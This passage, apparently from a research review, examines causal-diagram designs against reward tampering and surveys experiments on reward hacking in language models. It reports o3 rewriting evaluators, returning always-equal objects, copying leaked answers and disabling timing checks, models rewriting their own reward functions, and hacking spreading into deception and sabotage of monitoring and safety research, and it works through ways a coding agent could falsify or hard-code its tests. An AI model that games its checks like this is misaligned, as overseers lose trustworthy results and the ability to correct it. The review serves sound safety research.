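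Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and conversation length did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, taller than any block could be.

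Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower when that was the only task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the tower. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the measure captures a stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

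These results concern models from early 2025 and a few simple tasks. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length, but those often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. The measure covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A low score could mean a model is pursuing some other goal from its training, such as finishing quickly, but the test doesn't identify that goal.

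Unlike the group's earlier work, the study uses no causal diagram and does not change any objective. The early designs assumed a highly goal-directed agent and tried to make its goal safe. The study's measure could instead help developers notice when a model becomes more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers could also use it as a training target to make models more autonomous.

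### Whether goal-directedness can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They mainly criticise the definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Under that definition, a decision is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming it optimises for that goal. The standard example is a mouse heading for cheese in a maze.

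Some of their counterexamples involve a mouse that cannot affect the outcome. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one searching as well as it can. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that comparing performance with measured ability, as the block-stacking study did, might deal with such cases.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three goals. The same difficulty arises when a safety researcher asks whether a language model is trying to keep administrators from accessing its server. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

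They also argue that causal influence diagrams fail beyond toy examples because each diagram models only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on the other's strategy. The working group helped develop versions for several agents, but the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The block-stacking study avoids part of this objection because the experimenters state the goal and fix the scoring rule in advance. However, the objection still applies to the goals that matter most for reward tampering, which nobody wrote into the prompt. The objection is also partly consistent with the group's own theorems on the limits of prediction from behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject such measures as practical tools, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them and to study agents in realistic simulations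 with other agents.

They are less convincing on whether one can find goals inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The failure of one kind of probe on one kind of network is weak evidence about what could be found in a language model's internal activity while it works on a task.

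In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate text versions of grid mazes to a goal square. From the model's internal activations, they decoded a rough map that included the model's position and the goal, as well as plans several steps ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with what they decoded.

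The model also responded to things that only looked like goals. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might conclude that the key was one of the model's goals. The experiment supports examining models' internals as well as their behaviour. However, the researchers knew the goal in advance and searched for information about it, and it would be harder to find a goal that nobody had specified.

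### New uses for the diagrams

Other researchers have meanwhile put causal influence diagrams to new uses. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had language-model agents draw the diagrams themselves. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reads its task and the available actions, then builds a diagram with PyCID, the working group's software library. A checking function looks for structural errors such as cycles.
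2. The program converts the diagram into text and adds it to the model's prompt. The model identifies where it is in the diagram and considers the likely consequences before it acts.
3. After each action, the model can update the diagram with what it has learned.

Hahm and colleagues tested this on RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 cases in which a coding agent receives harmful code or a request to write some. The table compares their method with an existing prompt that tells the agent to put safety first.

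| Model | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, causal prompt | Successful attacks, safety prompt | Successful attacks, causal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 46.9% | 54.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.0% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.3% | 50.7% | 42.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.3% | 34.8% | 59.9% | 52.1% |

The gain was larger on a test of agents that operate a mobile phone, where GPT-4o's refusal rate on risky tasks was 54 percentage points higher than with an existing safety prompt. Success on harmless phone tasks fell by up to 14% for some models, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages. The method helped less on AgentHarm, a benchmark that includes many openly harmful requests.

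This use of the diagrams has little in common with incentive design. It changes the prompt but not the model's training objective. The model draws the arrows itself, and the checking function tests whether the diagram is well formed but not whether it is accurate, so a missing path proves nothing about the model's incentives. These comparisons also do not separate the benefit of the causal structure from the benefit of making the model think longer about consequences.

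In June 2026, members of the original group used the diagrams to prove that a certain kind of training cannot guarantee honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. Suppose Y is the fact in question and U is the training reward. Since the developers can't observe Y, their feedback can't depend on it directly, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U.

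One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. The model could learn to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full reward in training. They give different answers only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, where the second policy labels the code correct.

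The main theorem generalises this example to training that rewards answers matching the evaluator's best guess and has no preference between agents that perform equally well. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that performs optimally will reproduce them, so none will be honest.

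The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but gives no probability for it. It doesn't cover training methods that favour some solutions over others with the same reward, as real methods may. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. They offer no solution, and they assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables.

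A missing arrow was desirable in the group's early papers, but here it is a problem because it means the reward cannot directly favour the honest answer.

Economists have also adopted the group's structural causal influence models. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extended them to problems such as how much a consumer should save. Their version lets earlier events limit the agent's options and makes it easier to join small models into large ones. They cite the reward-tampering paper as an example of what such models can do but do not develop its objectives.

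That paper, by Everitt and colleagues, had 50 citations in the Scopus database as of April 2026, according to its page at the Australian National University, or about 11 a year since its publication in November 2021. The count probably understates its influence, because Scopus mainly covers journals and conference proceedings, while much AI safety research appears only as preprints. The total also doesn't show whether interest rose or fell.

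Carey's thesis lists later research that used the group's incentive concepts to study unfairness, deception and manipulation, and a proposal to use the concepts in safety audits. Carey considers them a success for organising safety problems but only a "partial success" as a contribution to safe design. Only "a handful" of later works tried them in experiments.

### Priorities at Google DeepMind

Most of the designs came from DeepMind, which became Google DeepMind in 2023, so its published priorities are the best evidence of how much effort it was willing to put into them. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) named three "big bets" for the previous year and a half: amplified oversight, which means helping people judge the work of systems more capable than they are; testing advanced models for dangerous abilities; and interpreting models' internal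 workings.

Research on causal incentives was not among the bets, but Shah and colleagues called it a "long-running stream" and wrote that it continued to inform methods for managing an agent's incentives, such as supervising a model's reasoning process. The safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 by the time they wrote, so causal research may have become a smaller part of the team's work without losing any staff.

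In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published an overview of its approach to the safety of highly capable AI. Under the heading of transparency, it presented MONA as a way to keep an AI system's long-term plans understandable to people. The overview still included the idea of removing an incentive, but now as one part of a broader programme of monitoring and interpretability.

The team's next summary, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describes a larger change. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's main family of models. It now works closely with the Gemini teams to get safety methods into production. They say the team changed because current models probably resemble the systems that will speed up AI research, and because those systems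 may arrive soon.

The summary has a short section on causal research near the end. It covers what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. The team hopes to develop this work into practical tools for studying agents through their behaviour. Unlike the 2024 description, the section does not mention incentives or the design of objectives. MONA appears separately, under amplified oversight.

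Some of the early researchers made the same shift. Sebastian Farquhar, the first author of the paper on path-specific objectives, co-wrote both summaries. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the reward-tampering paper, now works on scheming, deception and AI control, according to a profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme. The profile lists power-seeking incentives and specification gaming as past research. But Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside survey, still lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among the company's safety teams.

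None of these documents explains why the group stopped proposing new objectives. Shah and Farquhar say the team moved most of its interpretability research away from sparse autoencoders, a popular method, after mostly negative results, but they report no comparable failure for incentive design. It is reasonable to infer that the group stopped because new objectives did not fit the models the company was building, and the team increasingly wanted results it could use on those models. The researchers may also have decided they needed a better theory of agents before they could design more objectives. Google DeepMind's priorities are not evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI thought of the designs. In 2024 Carey pointed mainly to technical obstacles, including the need for a causal graph and the fact that most leading AI systems do not use causal models.

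## Where language-model training departs from the designs' assumptions

Most of the technical obstacles arise because the agents developers now train differ from those in the early papers. Everitt and colleagues ended their reward-tampering paper with pseudo-code for each design. The program for a TI-ignoring agent takes a predictive model of the environment, the current state, a reward function and that function's current settings. It uses them to score every possible policy and choose an action. The agent runs the reward function each time it chooses an action, so the designer can decide which version it runs.

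A language-model agent usually has no such component. Developers first pretrain a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They then usually train it to imitate examples of good answers, and finally apply reinforcement learning. In each episode the model receives a task and writes text, some of which a surrounding program carries out as commands. The program adds the results to the text and the model continues until it stops or runs out of time. A grader then gives the whole episode a score R. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, training moves the network's weights in the direction

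(R − b) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ),

where hₜ is all the text before step t, aₜ is what the model wrote at that step, and b is a baseline, such as the average score of several attempts at the same task. Whatever the model did in an above-average attempt becomes more likely, and whatever it did in a below-average attempt becomes less likely.

The reward reaches the model only as a number, after the episode ends. The model may write out a plan before it acts, but nobody has given it a formula for scoring plans, and once training ends there may be no reward function at all. Current-reward-function optimization changes which reward function the agent uses to evaluate the future, and in a language-model agent trained this way, that change can only be made in the grader.

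Everitt and colleagues modelled agents that learn while deployed. They expected many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but left the details to others. Under either arrangement, tampering is possible if the agent acts in the same environment that computes its reward. Language models often do this during training, when the grader reads files that the model can edit.

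Developers could still build the kind of planner the papers describe. Reward models trained on human preferences can already score any piece of text, so the planner could query them as it needs to. It would also need a predictive model accurate enough to plan with, and its developers would have to be willing to spend compute searching through policies even though policy gradients already produce capable agents.

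### A coding agent that can edit its tests

Suppose a developer trains an agent to repair small programs. One program returns the number of days in a given month and year, but it treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, so it returns 29 instead of 28 for February 1900. The same folder contains four unit tests, which compare the program's output with expected answers, and the one for February 1900 fails. The agent can read and edit every file in the folder. When it finishes, the grader runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The published definitions of the causal designs are enough to work out how they would apply to this invented example.

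The decision A is the agent's whole series of edits, treated as one choice. C is the finished program, T₁ is the tests at the start, T₂ is the tests in the folder when the grader runs, and R is the reward. W is whether the program is correct for every month and year. The dotted arrow is an information link.

```
T₁ ····> A ───> C ───> W
│        │      │
│        v      v
└──────> T₂ ──> R
```

Two paths lead from the agent's decision to the reward. The developer wants the agent to take A → C → R by repairing the program. The agent can also take A → T₂ → R by changing the expected answer for February 1900 from 28 to 29, which is reward tampering. No arrow runs from W to R because the grader never directly checks whether the program is right.

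The agent has an instrumental control incentive on T₂ even if it repairs the program honestly. An honest agent earns 1, but it would earn 0 if its repaired program were run against the test file it could have produced by changing the expected answer to 29. It therefore has a reason to keep the tests correct, while an agent that leaves the program broken has a reason to falsify them.

In the notation of the original design, the developer replaces R(C; T₂) with R(C; T₁) by saving a copy of the tests before the episode and grading with the copy. Many engineers would take this precaution without drawing a diagram. It removes the arrow from T₂ to R, so no path leads from the decision through T₂ to the reward, and the incentive to edit the tests is gone. The agent can still edit the tests in the folder, but this no longer affects its score.

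A more detailed diagram, with a separate decision for each step, would still contain a path through T₂. The agent runs the tests in the folder to check its work, so editing them early can affect its later repairs and therefore its reward. This gives it a reason to keep the tests informative, or to add better ones, which the developer would welcome.

The saved copy has to include everything else that determines the score, such as the program that runs the tests, the settings files it loads and, if speed counts, the clock, because the agent could influence its reward through any of these that it can still change. The agent could also make its program return an object that the programming language treats as equal to every number. The saved tests would then pass unedited. This is closest to input tampering, because the tests receive false information about what the program does.

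### Hard-coded answers

The agent can also leave the tests alone and add a line to the program that returns 28 for February 1900. The program will still be wrong for 1800 and 2100, but all four tests will pass, whether the grader uses the tests in the folder or the saved copy. Hard-coding the answer is reward hacking because an incorrect program passes, but it isn't tampering because the agent has changed neither the tests nor their inputs.

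Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the task. Two correct the leap-year rule, one edits the test, one adds the special case for 1900 and four fail. The table shows R − b for each attempt, where b is the average score of all eight. A positive number means training makes the behaviour more likely.

| Attempt | Program right for every year | R − b, tests in the folder | R − b, saved copy |
|---|---|---|---|
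| Corrects the leap-year rule (2) | Yes | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Changes the expected answer (1) | No | +0.5 | −0.375 |
| Adds a special case for 1900 (1) | No | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Fails (4) | No | −0.5 | −0.375 |

When attempts are graded against the saved copy of the tests, training discourages editing the tests. But it reinforces the special case exactly as much as the honest repair, and it reinforces both more strongly than before, because fewer attempts succeed and each success scores further above the average.

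The causal designs cannot separate these two behaviours by removing a path, because both reach the reward along A → C → R. The diagram shows which variables the agent can use, but it doesn't distinguish a good program from a bad one. If the developer treated the program as delicate state and removed its effect on the reward, every attempt would earn the same score, and the agent would learn nothing. Decoupled approval cannot correct a mistaken judgement, so it doesn't help either if the supervisor relies on the same four tests.

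Everitt and colleagues defined reward tampering to exclude "gaming" a badly specified reward function, and they wrote that their designs leave open the problem of specifying a good one. Hard-coded answers therefore don't refute the designs, but the designs are less useful to a laboratory whose models mostly game their tests. Experiments are needed to measure how often models game tests and how often they tamper with rewards.

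Everitt and colleagues proposed one idea for input tampering that could also help here. A reward function with access to the agent's full history of observations and actions can detect which policy the agent has followed so far. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function can therefore reward only that policy. By the same argument, a grader that reads every edit could in principle withhold reward from the special case. Everitt and colleagues considered it impractical to reward only one exact policy, because anyone able to write such a reward function could usually write the policy directly. A practical grader would have to identify good work without being given the exact steps in advance.

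Developers can also hide the tests, which removes the information link from T₁ to A. An agent that doesn't know which years the grader will check can write special cases for them only by guessing. This is also a causal change, and the diagram represents it well, but it changes what the agent knows, not its objective. A program can still pass hidden tests and fail on a year that none of them covers.

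### Causal knowledge and the strength of incentives

Designers often lack the causal knowledge that incentive concepts require. However, Carey points out in the thesis's closing discussion that they don't always need a complete model of the environment. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users' preferences, for example, they need either the recommender's own model of the manipulation, so that they can make it ignore that effect, or a model of how preferences would change naturally. But most leading systems don't use explicit causal models, and data about users can be expensive. The redesigned system may also perform worse than the original.

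The coding agent's developer doesn't have this problem because they built the folder and the grader. The problem is much greater for an assistant rewarded according to its users' ratings, because its developer would need to know how each reply changes what a user believes or wants. So the causal designs are easiest to apply to files and programs, where ordinary precautions often achieve the same result. They could contribute more where an agent influences people, but the causal knowledge they need is hardest to get there.

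Carey also objects that the graphical tests show whether an incentive can be present but not how strong it is. For example, two coding agents that can always edit their tests successfully have identical diagrams even if one repairs programs correctly 95% of the time and the other only 5%. Editing the tests instead would raise the first agent's expected reward by 0.05 and the second's by 0.95. In their plain-language post for the working group, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation for response incentives. A graph shows whether an agent has any reason to respond to something, such as a command to switch off, but not whether it will respond appropriately.

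A designer who can remove the path doesn't need to know how strong the incentive was. Strength matters when a laboratory can't remove every path and has to decide which ones to deal with first. Carey recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing concepts and then looking for applications. One suggested problem is how to get AI systems to explain their decisions. A graph could show which observations might affect a decision, but researchers would still have to find out how much each one matters and whether the system can explain itself even when it would benefit from doing so.

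Carey also notes that measuring an incentive's strength can require knowing outcomes that no experiment can observe together, such as one person's opinion after each of two different decisions. For the same reason, many path-specific effects are impossible to identify.

The difficulty largely disappears for the coding agent, because the developer can run the program from one attempt with the test file from another. If the grader is deterministic, the result is exactly the quantity in the definition, and averaging over many pairs of attempts gives an estimate of the incentive's strength. For people, Carey thinks researchers can either add assumptions about which variables are independent or find definitions of incentives that are easier to test.

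### World models inside capable agents

Richens and Everitt offer their 2024 theorem on robust agents as a reply to people who doubt that causal safety methods are practical. They suggest that designers might use the agent's own causal model instead of building one. The theorem concerns agents that make good decisions after known changes to their environment, without retraining. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where the patients have already received a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

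The changes in their theorem are local interventions, each of which alters one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, and random mixtures of these. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an observer who knows the agent's best decision under every such mixture can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's utility.

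A simple case shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. An agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a hidden switch is on, and it knows that the switch is on with probability p. An observer who doesn't know p tells the agent that someone will turn the switch off with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The agent should guess "on" as long as (1 − q)p is greater than 0.5. If it changes its guess when q reaches 0.375, then p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. The proof combines many such turning points. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss some weak causal links.

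The proof covers only decisions that don't influence the environment variables on which utility depends, as in classification or prediction. An instrumental control incentive requires a path from the decision through such a variable to utility, so the theorem as proved doesn't apply to tasks in which an agent can tamper with its reward, including the coding task. Richens and Everitt expect that others can extend the theorem, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

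Carey has three other reasons to doubt that the theorem solves the practical problem. Real AI systems can't adapt to every possible change in their environment, so they need not contain the full causal model. Even if a system contains the answers to causal questions, they may be spread across millions of weights where designers can't easily read or change them. And the theorem concerns the effects of interventions, while measuring incentives can require combining outcomes from two incompatible decisions. Carey suggests testing whether leading systems have causal models at all, as researchers had begun to do with networks that play chess and Othello.

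A year later, *General agents contain world models* dealt with agents whose actions do change their environment. Its main theorem measures the agent's shortfall δ against the best policy in the real environment, not against the agent's own world model. If the agent's goals can contain up to n sub-goals in sequence, an observer who knows only its choices can estimate P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

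√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 50 and about 0.03 when n is 500.

The observer makes these estimates by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to take the same action in the same state many times. One goal is to reach a particular next state at most k times, and the other is to reach it more than k times. The agent's first action reveals which goal it has chosen. By varying k and seeing where the agent switches goals, the observer learns roughly how often the action leads to that state.

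The researchers tested a simplified version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The paper also proves an exception for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can act optimally without knowing the transition probabilities, so its choices can't be used to infer them.

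This result weakens two of Carey's objections. The observer doesn't need to read the agent's weights, and the agent needs to be competent at only a small set of goals. The proof does assume that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random, neither of which is generally true of language-model agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. The estimates are less precise for agents that act at random. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. The theorem for random policies also requires δ to be below one half.

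These theorems show that the information is present, but a designer would still have trouble using it. The environments are finite, and the observer has to ask about each transition separately. A coding agent's environment includes every possible arrangement of its files, so it has too many transitions for anyone to do this. *General agents contain world models* calls for methods that scale and mentions avoiding bad incentives among the possible uses of the recovered models.

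The recovered model may also lack the arrows that an incentive analysis needs. As the paper points out, transition probabilities usually can't show which of two variables causes the other if both change in the same step. Suppose a log file and the reward always change together. A designer worried about tampering wants to know whether the reward depends on the log, but the model would predict both correctly without showing this. Everitt and colleagues had themselves argued in the working group's post that most types of incentive can't be inferred without a causal model.

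The 2025 theorem proves that an agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Recovering the model wouldn't give the designer a way to change how the agent chooses its actions. To implement the original designs, the designer would have to build a planner around the recovered model and give the planner a reward function.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The early papers assume that an agent tries to maximize the objective it was given. Everitt and colleagues use the term "RL agent" for any agent that optimizes a reward signal, and they leave aside whether training might produce a model with some other goal. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that deep reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents that mainly care about reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which developers now use to train language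 models.

Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to clear up rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button triggers this training. It could press the button itself, but this would only make it press the button more often in future, and its training has given it no reason to want that. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because that might change its goal.

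Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, though many people assume it must. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that make this their aim. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean room. Some algorithms provably converge to the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs require the agent to try every action often enough. Turner thinks no real agent will explore so thoroughly, because some actions would destroy it.

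If this is right, the search for objectives that are safe to maximise is largely misdirected. Turner advises researchers to ask instead what kinds of thinking the training will strengthen. This is a more basic challenge to the causal designs than a missing world model, because the trained agent may not pursue the objective in the diagram.

Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the reward-tampering paper, and two colleagues make a strong case for the opposite view in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, August 2022). They consider an advanced agent that learns its goal from data and plans in an unfamiliar environment. When people send it a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent has to work out what they liked. It may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.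 If the agent believes this, it has a reason to take control of the reward.

In the coding example, the agent might infer that its goal is to write correct programs or that its goal is to make the grader send a 1. If a broken program passes all four tests, the reward fits only the second hypothesis. Grading with a saved copy of the tests doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the agent could still look for a way to alter the number the grader sends. Current-reward-function optimization avoids the ambiguity because the designer gives the agent the reward function directly, so the agent doesn't have to infer its goal from rewards, but ordinary language-model training doesn't provide this protection.

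In their paper, Cohen and colleagues rely on several assumptions about the agent. In *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford news article about the paper, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents to which these assumptions don't apply. Cohen and colleagues discuss some candidates in the paper, including myopic agents and agents that imitate people, and explain their main concerns about each.

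The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of agent. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and plans accordingly. Turner describes a network whose habits are gradually strengthened by training. A language-model agent has something in common with both, since developers train it with policy gradients but it can also reason in writing about what its graders want. Turner admits in the essay to not having analysed the effects of pretraining.

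Turner had argued that an agent would form other goals before it knew anything about reward. In a later post, *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdrew this argument for language models. They have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their thoughts about it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. Turner treats hard-coded answers as a separate matter, since a model can find an unintended solution without caring about its reward.

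That distinction concerns the agent's motives, whereas gaming and tampering differ in what the agent changes. A commenter on the post mentioned a model that was supposed to speed up a function and instead overwrote the timer to return zero. This is tampering, but it doesn't prove that the model wanted reward, because it may have taken the instruction to mean that the measured time should be as low as possible.

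If Turner is right, the causal diagrams are still informative, but they describe the training process better than they describe the trained model's goals. In the table of eight attempts, training under the ordinary grader strengthens test editing because that attempt earned an above-average score, whether the model edited the tests to gain reward, copied a habit from its pretraining data or thought the test was wrong. In all three cases, removing the path from the tests to the reward stops training from strengthening the behaviour. Turner similarly advises keeping the reward button out of reach of an agent that might press it by chance early in training.

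But removing the path doesn't guarantee that the trained model will leave the tests alone. The path test rules out only one reason for editing them, and the model may have learned others during pretraining or on tasks with less secure graders.

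## Experiments on reward hacking in language models

A causal diagram can show that a coding agent has an incentive to edit its tests. Researchers need experiments to learn how often a trained model does this and whether it behaves similarly on other tasks. Since 2024, they have mostly given language models tasks that contain loopholes and recorded what the models do. Some of the behaviour is reward tampering, which the causal designs target, but much of it is other kinds of reward hacking, such as copying a leaked answer.

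### From simple gaming to tampering

A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues connects the older research on tampering with the newer research on language models. They trained models on a curriculum of environments that offered increasing opportunities to game the reward, then tested them in held-out environments where a model could rewrite its own reward function.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which a model rewrote its reward function in less than 1% of cases, although nobody had trained it to do that. Denison and colleagues then tried retraining the models not to game and training them to be harmless, but neither measure eliminated the behaviour.

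The curriculum started with kinds of gaming that the causal designs don't address and led to tampering, which they do address. A developer who protects the reward function during training but leaves other loopholes open may therefore still get a model that tampers when it later can.

Uuk and colleagues consider this weak evidence about ordinary systems, because the curriculum was artificial and such conditions may not arise naturally. But the low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because reinforcement learning involves so many attempts that a rare behaviour can become common if it earns a high reward.

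### Commercial models in 2025

A year later, evidence of reward hacking came from commercial models that nobody had deliberately trained to cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how they behaved on programming and AI-research tasks that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, uses to measure what models can do. Most of its examples come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

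In one task, o3 had to solve programming-contest problems. It replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reports success. This is tampering with the reward function, and a protected copy of the evaluator would have stopped it.

In another case, o3 skipped a demanding computation and returned an object that counts as equal to anything, so it passed the scoring code's comparison with the right answer. The coding agent could have tampered with its tests' inputs in the same way.

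A third case combines two kinds of hacking. o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. Copying a leaked answer is reward hacking but not tampering. The program also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure the real running time, which is input tampering.

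METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated every time. One likely reason for the difference is that models could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to get around and may have given them the idea of cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

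When the evaluators asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task matched what the user intended, it answered "no" every time, so ignorance does not explain these results. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way.

o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations. METR treats the cheating as evidence of what the model had learned in training environments that were probably similar. A causal diagram of the evaluation would contain no reward for the model to pursue, so the path test would not have predicted the cheating.

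### How hacking spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to hack rewards in the kind of coding environments the company uses for real training. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that as the models learned to hack, they became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

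That result makes reward hacking a more serious problem for developers of coding agents. A falsified test does little harm by itself, but rewarding it may change how the model behaves in settings unrelated to tests. The study does not show that every kind of hacking has this effect, or that every model would respond the same way.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller environment where they could follow the spread more closely. The model has to combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 14 from 2, 3 and 4 with 2 + 3 × 4. One file contains the problem and a space for the answer, and another contains the test. The model can edit both.

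The researchers trained models on a proxy reward, which is 1 if the test in the folder passes. To detect hacking, they used a separate true reward, which is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, whatever the model has done to the files. Grading with saved copies of both files, as in the coding-agent example, would give the true reward, so all the hacking in this environment is tampering.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then trained the others to imitate about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. They had followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of these passed only because o4-mini had cheated without being asked to.

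After this preparation, reinforcement learning led some of the models to hack almost every problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of problems in its final evaluation. The hacking rate of Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, stayed close to zero after the same training, and the researchers could only speculate about why.

The demonstrations also affected how the models cheated. The Qwen model that had seen them almost always rewrote the test so that it passed. A smaller model that had learned without them changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. The corresponding move in the rocks-and-diamonds grid would be to flip a reward parameter.

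Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. The models had practised tampering, but on these problems they hard-coded answers to the tests they could see, which involves no tampering. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for a related model specialised in code.

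This strengthens the case for closing tampering paths during training, because a model can learn a habit from an open path and keep it after the path is closed. It also shows that the behavior can spread in both directions, since Denison and colleagues had found that simple gaming led to tampering.

### Measurements from 2026

Several groups have since built benchmarks to measure reward hacking across many models. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that an agent can complete honestly. One task is to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and finished in two steps.

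The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The best comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining data. V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, had a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Thaman does not attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

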